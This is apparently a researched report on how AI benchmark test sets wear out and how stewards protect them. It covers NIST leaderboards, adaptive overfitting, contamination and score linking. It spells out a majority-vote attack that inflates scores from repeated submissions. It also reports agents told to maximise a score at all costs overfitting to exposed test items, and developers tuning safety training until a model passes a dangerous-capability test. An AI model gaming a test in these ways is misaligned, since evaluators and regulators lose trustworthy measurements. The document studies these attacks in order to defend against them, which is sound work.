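NIST's *OpenMT Challenge 2015* (2015) describes a leaderboard for translating text messages, online chat and telephone conversations from Arabic and Chinese. NIST wanted to attract more participants by making entry easier. It kept the challenge open for about six months instead of the usual week and allowed up to five submissions a day. On the planned schedule, from November 18, 2015 to May 30, 2016, a participant could have made more than 900 submissions.

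NIST limited what participants could learn from these attempts by giving them scores on only 40% of the test set. Suppose a participant makes a hundred small changes and keeps those that raise the visible score. Some will be real improvements, which should also help on the other 60%, but others will only suit peculiarities of the visible part. If the visible score rises by five points and the score on the rest by two, the participant has probably spent much of its effort on those peculiarities. The drawback is that participants get noisier feedback, since it comes from less text.

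NIST (2024) later ran a video leaderboard as part of TREC, using the same test set as four earlier events in 2022 and 2023. Participants downloaded the videos and ran systems on their own hardware, so those who returned had already had a long time to study the inputs. In a progress test, they would at least have agreed to delete the videos.

### Sending the software to NIST

With system delivery, developers send NIST their software and the test data stays where it is. NIST's face recognition evaluations work this way. NIST publishes a specification of how its test program will pass images to the software and how the software must return its answers. Developers build their software to this specification, check it with tools that NIST provides, and send it in. NIST then runs it on images that the developers never receive.

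This arrangement protects the inputs as well as the answers. It also lets a steward use photographs of real people that it has no right to pass on. Because the images stay at NIST, it can reuse them with less risk than under the honor system. Scores can still leak information if a developer studies its results and submits a revised version, so the number of attempts matters here too.

The arrangement takes a lot of preparation. For one evaluation of face recognition in video, partly funded by the Department of Homeland Security, NIST set aside three months to publish the interface and collect public comments. Developers then had three periods to submit software, the last of which closed almost sixteen months after the process began. NIST also has to provide the computers and deal with software that fails, and developers have to trust NIST with their products.

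System delivery may be worth the trouble for a buyer. NIST warned readers not to use its 2012 translation results to choose a commercial product. Companies had generally entered research systems, and NIST had scored only their output. A delivered system is closer to something a customer could install, and NIST has watched it run. Przybocki therefore lists purchasing decisions among the uses of system delivery. NIST can also keep the software and run it on later test data, if it has permission and machines that can still run it.

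### The AI Technology Evaluation

The AI Technology Evaluation, NIST's newest program, tests models that interpret both text and images. Outside organisations can contribute in two ways. *Data providers* supply a task and a dataset that others cannot get, and learn how leading models perform on them. *Model providers* submit models and learn how those models compare with others on the same data.

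The program began with three tests:

- **Quantum dots.** These are tiny semiconductor devices that can trap single electrons. The model sees one of 641 images of electrical measurements and gives the probability that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot.
- **Genomics.** The model sees one of 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data, with text describing some genetic variants. It decides whether the description is correct throughout.
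- **Public safety.** The model sees three frames from a video and answers whether they show a public safety event. There are 3,000 such sets, taken from scripted videos.

NIST created or collected the data for all three in April 2026. The test setup can vary very little between models. In the public safety test, for example, NIST (2026) specifies three images and a fixed prompt, and the model has to answer yes or no. This makes scores easier to compare, though the prompt may suit some models badly.

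Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the program as focused on analysing model safety. But the first three tests measure how well a model does specialised work with images, and none measures a dangerous ability. The program is relevant to frontier safety mainly as a way of keeping test data from developers.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores, for an unnamed open model released in the fall of 2025. On two of the tests, the model did worse than it would have by guessing. Its average error rate in genomics was 56%, compared with about 50% for flipping a coin. On quantum dots, its mean squared error was 0.27. A program that gave each possibility a probability of one third without looking at the image would have an error of 0.22 or less.

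The model did much better on public safety, where it scored 0.07. A perfect score is 0, and a program that always answered "no" would score 1, so this test may saturate much sooner than the other two. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

NIST hopes to grow the program to hundreds of tests and expects to automate it fully, but capacity is limited for now. NIST (2026) says it will at first choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests, while models wait in a queue. It will publish each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *FAQs* caution that the results may not carry over to other data and tasks because there are still few tests.

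NIST accepts any model that works with the program's interface and meets its rules. It promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

How well the program keeps its images from developers depends on where the model runs. If a developer gives NIST a copy of the model, the images can stay on NIST's computers, as in the face recognition tests. If the model runs on the developer's servers, NIST has to send the developer every image and rely on its promise not to keep them.

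The answers would stay at NIST in both cases, but a developer with the images might be able to work out many of the answers. For the quantum dot test, NIST (2026) had four experts independently check the labels of all 641 images by eye. A developer could hire experts to do much the same.

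## How quickly does a test wear out?

Hiding the answers slows a test's wear but doesn't stop it. Developers who keep whichever version of a system scores best gradually fit it to the test, and the system's score then overstates how well it would do on new items of the same kind. Statisticians call this *adaptive overfitting*. Contamination, in which test items enter a model's training data, can happen before anyone tests the model. A steward therefore has to track both how many scores it gives out and where its items have appeared.

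### What a score gives away

If developers choose all their systems before they see any score, repeated use does little harm. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound for k systems and a test of n items. The chance that any of the k scores differs from the system's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, a single score is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy, and 500 scores are all within 7.0. The margin grows slowly with k, in proportion to √(log k / n).

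The bound assumes that the items are a fresh sample for every system. That stops being true once a developer looks at earlier scores before deciding what to submit, because the new system then contains information about these particular items. The error can now grow in proportion to √(k/n). A developer with no skill at all could exploit this on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items:

1. The developer submits 500 lists of random answers. Most score within two or three points of 50%.
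2. In every list that scored below 50%, the developer swaps each yes and no, so that a list with 48% right now has 52% right. The lists now average 51.3%.
3. For each item, the developer takes the answer that most of the 500 lists give, and submits the result.

On a typical item, about 256 of the 500 lists are now right, give or take 11. That is only about 6 more than half, but it makes the majority right on about 71% of the items. On new items, the same method would score 50%.

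The best of the 500 random lists would have scored only about 55%. The other 16 points come from combining the information in all the scores. Blum and Hardt describe a version of this attack that discards the weaker lists instead of inverting them. The attacker doesn't need to see the items, because a program can turn any input into an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no. The attack could therefore also work when developers send their software to the steward, if they get enough scores back.

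Honest work can go wrong in a similar way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who tries to predict labels from 10,000 variables, all of them random noise. The analyst checks each variable on the training data and on 10,000 test items, and keeps only those that correlate with the label in the same direction on both. A classifier built from the 500 most strongly correlated of these scored over 63% on the test items, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the test items to choose the variables.

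### Two ways to ration scores

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* that tells developers less. Developers can do what they like with their own training data, but an algorithm stands between them and the hidden items:

1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the hidden items.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two are close.
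3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the hidden accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

A model that scored 80.0% on the training data and 80.4% on the hidden items would receive a reported score of 80.0%. A model that scored 90% on the training data and 81% on the hidden items would receive roughly 81% and use one unit of the budget. The number of reported scores can grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided the number of overfitted submissions grows no faster than the square of the number of hidden items.

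The guarantee is much weaker in practice. The formula in the proof requires about 65 million hidden items to keep 500 answers within five points with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and the looser ones in their experiment were enough to prevent the overfitting in the noise example. The method also needs training data that resembles the hidden items, or almost every submission will look overfitted and use up the budget. A steward testing language models would probably have to publish matching practice items.

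Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is a simpler arrangement for leaderboards:

1. The steward scores a new submission on the hidden items and compares it with the participant's best published score.
2. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the steward publishes it, rounded, as the new best.
3. Otherwise the steward repeats the old best score.

Most of the 500 random lists would get the same reply under this rule, so the developer could not tell which ones to invert. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the attack, adapted to the Ladder, on 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce.

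With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the developer chooses the submissions. Extra submissions therefore raise this bound only slightly, but halving it takes about eight times as many items. No leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee covers only the best score so far. A safety tester usually wants a result for every model, including one that does worse than its predecessor. To preserve the guarantee, the tester would have to keep those lower scores from the developer. A participant with several accounts also weakens the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

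Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, under the Ladder's rules. A few of the top ten changed places, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The original competition had shown little overfitting, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to a normal ranking, but not how much it would help against overfitting.

Evaluation suites for language models usually report several scores, which can reveal more about the test items than a single score does. With a single score, a submission reveals information only if it sets a new record. With ten categories that readers can weight as they like, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the number of items needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions,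 if the number of categories is fixed, but with √k once the number of categories is large enough compared with log k. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission answered each question with one of two existing models, chosen at random, and a final submission combined the promising ones by majority vote. The attacker made up to 32,768 submissions and saw a submission's category scores only if no earlier submission had scored at least as high in every category. The final submission came first on the reused questions, but not on held-back ones, in 95% of trials on average. When the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record, the figure was 49%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

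### What happened to heavily used tests

Researchers had used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

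The newer models generally lost less accuracy than the older ones. Adaptive overfitting would be expected to hurt the newer models most, since their designers had more years of published scores to learn from. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older kind of method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet the best model fell by 10.7 points and AlexNet, an early neural network, by 12.5. The order of the models hardly changed, and a one-point lead on the old test corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

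Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models recovered their old ImageNet scores almost exactly. This is good evidence that the rankings were sound, but the harder images could still hide a small amount of overfitting. The result also matters to any steward who replaces a test, because the new test can differ in difficulty even when its makers copy the original procedure with great care.

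An accident made a cleaner comparison possible. MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, was built by rearranging images from NIST data. Its test set originally had 60,000 digits, but researchers used only 10,000 and the rest were lost. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the exact procedure for making MNIST was lost too. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 digits from NIST's originals. Over 25 years, hundreds of publications had reported results on the surviving 10,000 digits, and none on the missing ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that Yadav and Bottou observed no overfitting. A steward could create such a reserve deliberately by collecting more items than it needs and locking some away. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

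Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning contests, holds back part of a competition's test data and uses it once, for the final ranking. Participants see their scores on the other part throughout the competition. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the rankings on the two parts in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

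Real tests last much longer than they would in the worst case, and there are several explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the systems. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images. Models of the same accuracy that made mistakes independently would have matched on 62%. When systems are similar, there are fewer separate opportunities for a score to be misleading by chance. Accounting for this similarity let them guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models.

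Larger tests wear out more slowly. By one calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score 257,397 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, if nobody uses earlier scores to choose the models. There is also evidence that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no tests.

AI agents could undo some of this protection, since they can try far more versions than a person can. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on the language model Claude develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts per task. The agents saw only their scores on a reused set of hidden data, and those scores stayed close to the models' scores on fresh data in all eight tasks.

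Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the successful methods. They gave a second agent a description of each method in at most 32 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), with no access to the hidden data. The second agent matched or came within 5% of the original result in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of the test. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat their previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores, so developers may lose very little if a Ladder gives them only one-bit replies.

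The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues let them see the hidden examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the result on the exposed data was more than 10% better than on fresh data. The reassuring results therefore depend on the items staying hidden and on developers wanting a better system more than a better score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a system's settings directly on test data as common, and finds no earlier study that isolated the effect when every competing system is tuned this way.

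### When items enter the training data

Language models learn from text gathered across the web, so they can accidentally be trained on a published test. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, where developers have trouble filtering them out. As early as 2020, an audit of the language model GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as possibly present in its training data. But finding an item in the training data doesn't show how much that raised the model's score.

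Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training dozens of small language models from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set's 5,000 competition problems to the training text. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. The gains disappeared when the problems had new wording or new numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems.

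The largest model tested had 344 million *parameters* (the adjustable numbers learned in training), far fewer than a frontier model has. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but also lost that advantage more easily when trained further on fresh text. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many copies it would take to inflate a frontier model's score.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used larger models, and tasks that could not be solved by ability alone. A task might ask the model to choose which of four thresholds belongs in a short program. Only a private list determines which is right, so a model that hasn't seen the list has to guess. The study used two models and two programming languages, with 1,024 tasks in each language. For each combination of model and language, Singh trained two copies of the model, each on the private facts for a different half of the tasks.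 For every task, one copy had seen the relevant fact and the other had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

The copies that had not seen the fact scored about 25%, about what guessing would score. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. After Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh also changed the structure of the data or the program, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

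The two studies seem to disagree about rewording because their models had learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce long solutions, and a small change could cause errors. Singh's models had learned a short fact that applied however the task was worded. Stewards therefore can't rely on rewording to make leaked items usable again.

A developer also cannot be sure of removing leaked items by searching for exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) searched the training data of Olmo, an open language model, for reworded duplicates of test items. They found them for 76% of the items in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. When they trained models on reworded duplicates at realistic rates, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, though the effect varied between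 benchmarks.

The gains extended to other items in the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form, but mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. Some of the inflation may therefore remain if a steward replaces leaked questions with new ones written to exactly the same pattern.

### How reliable is detection?

An outsider who can't inspect a model's training data has to infer contamination from the model's behavior. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models. The methods were correct in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%, compared with about half for a coin toss.

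One of their experiments used four sizes of Pythia, an open model with public training data. The auditor got 2,000 documents at a time, about the size of a typical benchmark, and had to decide whether the model had trained on them. The auditor made 32 such decisions with each method.

| Method | What the auditor compares | Correct verdicts out of 32 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The model's familiarity with the suspect items and with similar items it has never seen | 28 | False alarms if the two sets differ in style or subject |
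| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspect items and artificial imitations of them | 12 | Too few items to produce good imitations |
| CoDeC | The model's confidence with and without another example from the same dataset | 16 | Cannot separate seen and unseen parts of similar material |

CoDeC got its 16 correct verdicts by calling every set contaminated. LLM Dataset Inference did well, but it needs matching items that the model has certainly not seen, which outside auditors rarely have. A steward that kept some secret when it built the test could use them to check for both adaptive overfitting and contamination. The auditor also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which a company may not provide for a closed model.

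The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that no single method detects every kind of contamination, and that methods good at spotting exact copies do worse on reworded ones. At present, a positive result is a reason to investigate, but a negative result is not enough to conclude that a model is uncontaminated. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable evidence.

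### How many scores can a steward give out?

How quickly a test wears out depends on the number of items, how much each reply reveals and how large an error the steward can accept. The table applies both the bound for systems chosen in advance and the voting trick to yes-or-no tests of three sizes.

| Items | Error margin for 500 systems chosen in advance | Exact scores needed for a false gain of 5 points | Exact scores needed for a false gain of 10 points |
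|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 points | About 25 | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 4.1 points | About 75 | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 points | About 250 | About 1,000 |

A steward that withholds all scores until every system has been submitted can therefore accept hundreds of entries. A steward that returns exact scores after every attempt may have to stop after a few dozen to protect the test against a determined attacker. NIST's 2015 translation leaderboard allowed each participant more than 900 submissions. On a yes-or-no test of 1,000 items, that many exact scores would let a participant gain more than 25 points without improving its system.

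These limits are probably much too strict for ordinary research, given how well ImageNet and the Kaggle competitions held up. They make more sense when a score decides a contract or a regulator's approval, because a developer then gains from the score itself. On a test of dangerous ability, the developer usually wants a low score, and one who keeps adjusting a model's safety training until the model passes can overfit to the test. The score will then understate the danger.

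A test lasts longer if each submission gets only a one-bit reply saying whether it improved. For a test of 5,000 items, Bertran and colleagues calculate a margin of 4.7 points after 50 submissions and seven improvements. The same formula gives about 7.0 points after 500 submissions and ten improvements. The steward should also limit the release of category scores, since Allouah and Duchi's attack succeeded much more often with them.

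A steward can also measure the wear directly by occasionally scoring the leading systems on its reserve items, without telling the developers the result. It can then replace the main test if the systems do clearly worse on the reserve. If each set has 1,000 items and a system gets about 70% right, a gap of up to four points could be chance.

None of these limits protects against contamination. A progress test like NIST's gives each participant very few scores, so adaptive overfitting poses little risk, but a participant who keeps the texts can train on them after a single round. Once items are public, a steward should assume that the training data of any later model may include them, even if nobody has submitted a system for scoring.

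## How can scores be compared when the test itself has changed?

Replacing overused questions protects a test against contamination, but scores may then change because of the new questions rather than the systems. Closely copying the original test's method doesn't rule this out. Recht and colleagues did so when they made a new version of ImageNet's test set, and it still turned out harder.

A steward can compare scores from two versions of a test by keeping part of the test fixed, running both versions in the same year, or using a statistical model to estimate how hard each item is.

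### Anchors and side-by-side runs

An *anchor* is an item or a system that stays the same across two versions of a test, so that evaluators can put scores from both versions on one scale. In NIST's translation progress test, every item was an anchor. More often, a steward keeps some items and replaces the rest. If last year's systems averaged 60% on 50 shared questions and this year's average 68%, the average on those questions has risen eight percentage points, however hard the new questions are.

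This assumes that the shared questions have not leaked and that they still measure the same thing. A question can stop measuring the same thing even if its wording stays the same. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. Its first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, according to Edward Haertel's history of NAEP in the National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium* (2017). Students who failed such a question today would not necessarily be worse at mathematics than those of 1973.

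An old system can also be an anchor, if the steward can still run it on the new test. But one system is not enough, because harder questions rarely lower every system's score by the same amount. On Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, an older kind of classifier scored 12.5 points lower than on the original test, while the best model scored 2.9 points lower. A steward who had kept only the older classifier and added its 12.5-point loss back to every score would have put the best model's accuracy at 108%.

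In a side-by-side run, which NAEP calls a *bridge study*, similar groups take the old and new versions in the same year. The groups differ in ability only by chance, so any difference in results too large to be chance must come from the versions. The comparison works only if the steward can still carry out the old procedure exactly. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can give the same model both versions without it learning from the first.

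NAEP ran a bridge study in 2004, when it stopped using tapes to pace students through the questions, removed "I don't know" as an answer and began to offer accommodations to students with disabilities. Nine-year-olds averaged 219 in reading under the old procedure and 216 under the new one. But the gap was one point at the 90th percentile and seven points at the 10th, mainly because the new procedure excluded fewer students with disabilities. Adding three points to every new score would have been wrong for most students. NAEP published both sets of results for 2004 and started a new trend line from the new procedure's results.

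Each link between versions also adds random error, partly because the group that takes the old version is usually small. If every link had an independent standard error of one point, a comparison across nine links would have a standard error of three points.

### Linking with item response theory

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that separate the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of its items. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a system answers an item correctly is

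P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope, which sets how quickly the probability rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the slope is 1, the chance is 73% for a system one unit above the item's difficulty and 88% for a system two units above it.

An analyst estimates all these values together from the record of right and wrong answers. The answers don't fix the zero point, because adding five to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities the same. Analysts often set zero at the average ability of the systems tested. If next year's systems are better, zero will then mark a higher level of ability, and analysts can use the shared items to estimate how much higher.

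Suppose that every item has a slope of 1 in both years and that the two tests share three items.

| Shared item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The shared items look 1.0 easier on average on the new scale, so the analyst adds 1.0 to all the new abilities and difficulties. (If the slopes had also changed, the analyst would have had to stretch or shrink the scale as well.)

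The best old system had an ability of 0.9. The old test's other questions all had a difficulty of 0, so it got about 71% of them right. The best new system has an ability of 0.5 on the new scale, and the new questions also have a difficulty of 0.5, so it gets 50%. The new system is more able despite its much lower raw score, with an ability of 1.5 on the old scale. It should get 82% on the old questions, while the old system should get only 35% on the new ones.

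A leak would distort this result. If many of the new systems had memorised item 3, its difficulty on the new scale might be −1.1 instead of 0.4. The average difference would be 1.5, and every new system's estimated ability would rise by an extra half unit, even if that system had never seen the item. The best system's apparent progress would almost double, from 0.6 to 1.1.

An analyst would probably notice this leak, because results on item 3 changed much more than results on the other two. If all three had leaked, their results might have changed by similar amounts and raised no suspicion. Programs therefore use many shared items and check each one. NAEP linked its reading tests for 17-year-olds through 71 items in 1980, 53 in 1984 and 87 in 1988. In 1994 it treated three of its 195 long-term reading items as new because students' answers to them no longer fitted the earlier pattern.

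The model also assumes that an item's difficulty doesn't depend on its position in the test, the items around it or the time allowed. NAEP's *Context Effects* acknowledges that these influences are "certainly present in any application", and in 1986 they ruined a national set of results.

### The reading scores nobody believed

The Educational Testing Service took over NAEP in 1983, redesigned it and introduced item response theory. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that between the next two reading tests, in 1984 and 1986, scores fell substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds and rose slightly among 13-year-olds. The 17-year-olds' fall was equivalent to about two years of learning.

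Officials doubted the drop in NAEP reading scores from the start. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that they asked test publishers and state officials whether other reading tests had shown a similar decline, and none had. NAEP results in other subjects looked normal. Officials also checked the sampling and the statistics, and considered whether students had been upset by the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day when some were taking the test, but none of this explained the drop.

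*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel Haertel chaired for the Education Department found several differences between the 1984 and 1986 tests. Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more questions about their background, which may have hurt weaker readers most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds was too high, because stricter graduation rules might have driven some weak students out of school before the test. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the decline in scores was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics.

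The 1986 data could not settle this dispute because both the test and the students had changed. So in 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of students. It could then separate the effect of the redesign from changes in teaching by comparing the two versions within 1988 and the same version across years.

The final report was Zwick, Beaton and colleagues' *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), the report attributed most of the drop to the different context in which students saw the 1984 questions in 1986. It estimated that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Haertel's history also points to context, particularly the changed positions of questions in the booklets.

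NAEP never published the 1986 results as part of the trend. The series from the National Center for Education Statistics goes from 289 in 1984 to 290 in 1988 for 17-year-olds, and from 211 to 212 for 9-year-olds. The recovery counts against Chall's explanation, because a decline caused by new teaching methods would probably not have reversed in two years. But the report described the results as "not fully understood", and nobody isolated a single cause.

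Its rule for later assessments was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use new items to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. A steward would then know how an item performs before any published trend depends on it. NAEP's next contract required field tests of any change in design.

Albert Beaton, who wrote the rule, acknowledged that nobody could follow it exactly, and following it closely also causes problems. NAEP kept its long-term tests almost unchanged through the 1990s, and Haertel argues in a paper for the National Assessment Governing Board that the ageing questions may have made the tests worse at measuring change. By 2004 the science questions were so out of date that the board left science out of the series.

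NAEP avoids the problem by running two series. The long-term trend tests still follow objectives from around 1980, while the main assessment gets a new framework about every ten years. A steward of AI tests could likewise keep one slowly changing suite for trends and another for current questions. The steward would have to pay for both, and the two might show different trends, as NAEP's do to some extent where they overlap.

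### Scoring software and test setup

A steward can make new scores incomparable with old ones by changing how a test is scored, even if the questions stay the same. BLEU, the translation score based on overlapping word sequences, includes a penalty for short output. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the phrases it was likely to get right. If the output has c words and the human reference translation has r words, the penalty factor is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller.

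NIST used four human translations of each text, so its scoring script needed a rule for setting the reference length, r. The 2008 rule used the length of the shortest translation, and the 2009 rule used the length closest to that of the system's output. For a 95-word output with references of 90, 96 and 110 words, the 2008 rule sets r to 90, and the brevity penalty is a factor of 1. The 2009 rule sets r to 96, and the factor is exp(1 − 96/95), or about 0.99. If that output scored 0.400 under the 2008 rule, it would score 0.396 under the 2009 rule.

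That difference is about a fifth of BBN's gain on Arabic between the two years, so it could noticeably distort a trend. NIST avoided the problem by rescoring the 2008 output with the 2009 script, which it could do only because it still had the output. In 2012 NIST published scores from both its own script and IBM's. BBN's Arabic system scored 0.4951 with one and 0.4949 with the other on the progress test, so by then the choice of script hardly mattered.

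With current AI models, a change in the test setup can also change a score. Suppose model A scores 70% on a reasoning test with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to it, while model B scores 79% with the standard setup.

The choice of setup would then reverse the ranking. B leads by nine points when both are tested with the same setup, but someone who compared B's 79% with A's 100% would think B was 21 points behind.

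In every evaluation, a steward can report a standard result for comparing models and an adapted result as evidence of how much each model can do. If the standard setup has to change, the steward should run several models on both the old and new setups in the same year, because the change may affect scores differently for different developers' models.

### One scale for many benchmarks

AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by the research group Epoch AI, so no single benchmark covers a long period. The group's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links 41 benchmarks. It uses the two-parameter formula, but treats each benchmark as an item and replaces the probability of a right answer with the expected score on the benchmark.

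Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks by showing their relative difficulty. Suppose a group of models scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one. The new one must be much harder, so a later model that scores 60% on it gets a high index even if nobody has run that model on the old one.

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two anchor models fix the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet always at 130 and GPT-5 always at 150. Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are about equally difficult, but as a model's index rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises by 10 percentage points on WeirdML and by 24 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since a benchmark hardly separates models that are far above or below its level.

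*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses such a scale to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations in progress. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

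Errors in the underlying scores are harder to check. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself, with consistent settings, and takes other results from official leaderboards and primary sources. If the outside results for newer models come from better setups, improvements in the setups will appear in the index as improvements in the models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, lists infrastructure for comparing scores in an "apples-to-apples way" among the work still to do.

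Contamination can bias the links too. If the models that connect an old benchmark to a new one had memorised part of the old one, the new one will look harder than it is, and later models that do well on it will be rated too highly. Missing results could also cause bias. Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models, and described its coverage of smaller models as spottier in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A developer could also raise its model's index by publishing only the model's best results.

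A more basic objection is that one number cannot describe a model's abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It proposes a version of the ECI with four kinds of ability. The objection matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model with an ordinary ECI score could still be unusually good at one dangerous task. The ECI is better suited to tracking general progress than to deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

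### NIST's guidance on statistical models

NIST published guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* summarises the guidance and distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark was drawn from. If a steward replaces all the questions, only generalized accuracy can be compared across the two versions.

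Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because chance affects which questions are chosen. Suppose a steward draws two sets of 200 questions at random from the same large pool, and a model can answer 70% of the pool. Its scores on the two sets could easily differ by up to nine points by chance, so a fall from 74% to 66% would not show that the model or the pool's difficulty had changed.

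NIST tried a generalized linear mixed model, which is closely related to item response theory, on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The method often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

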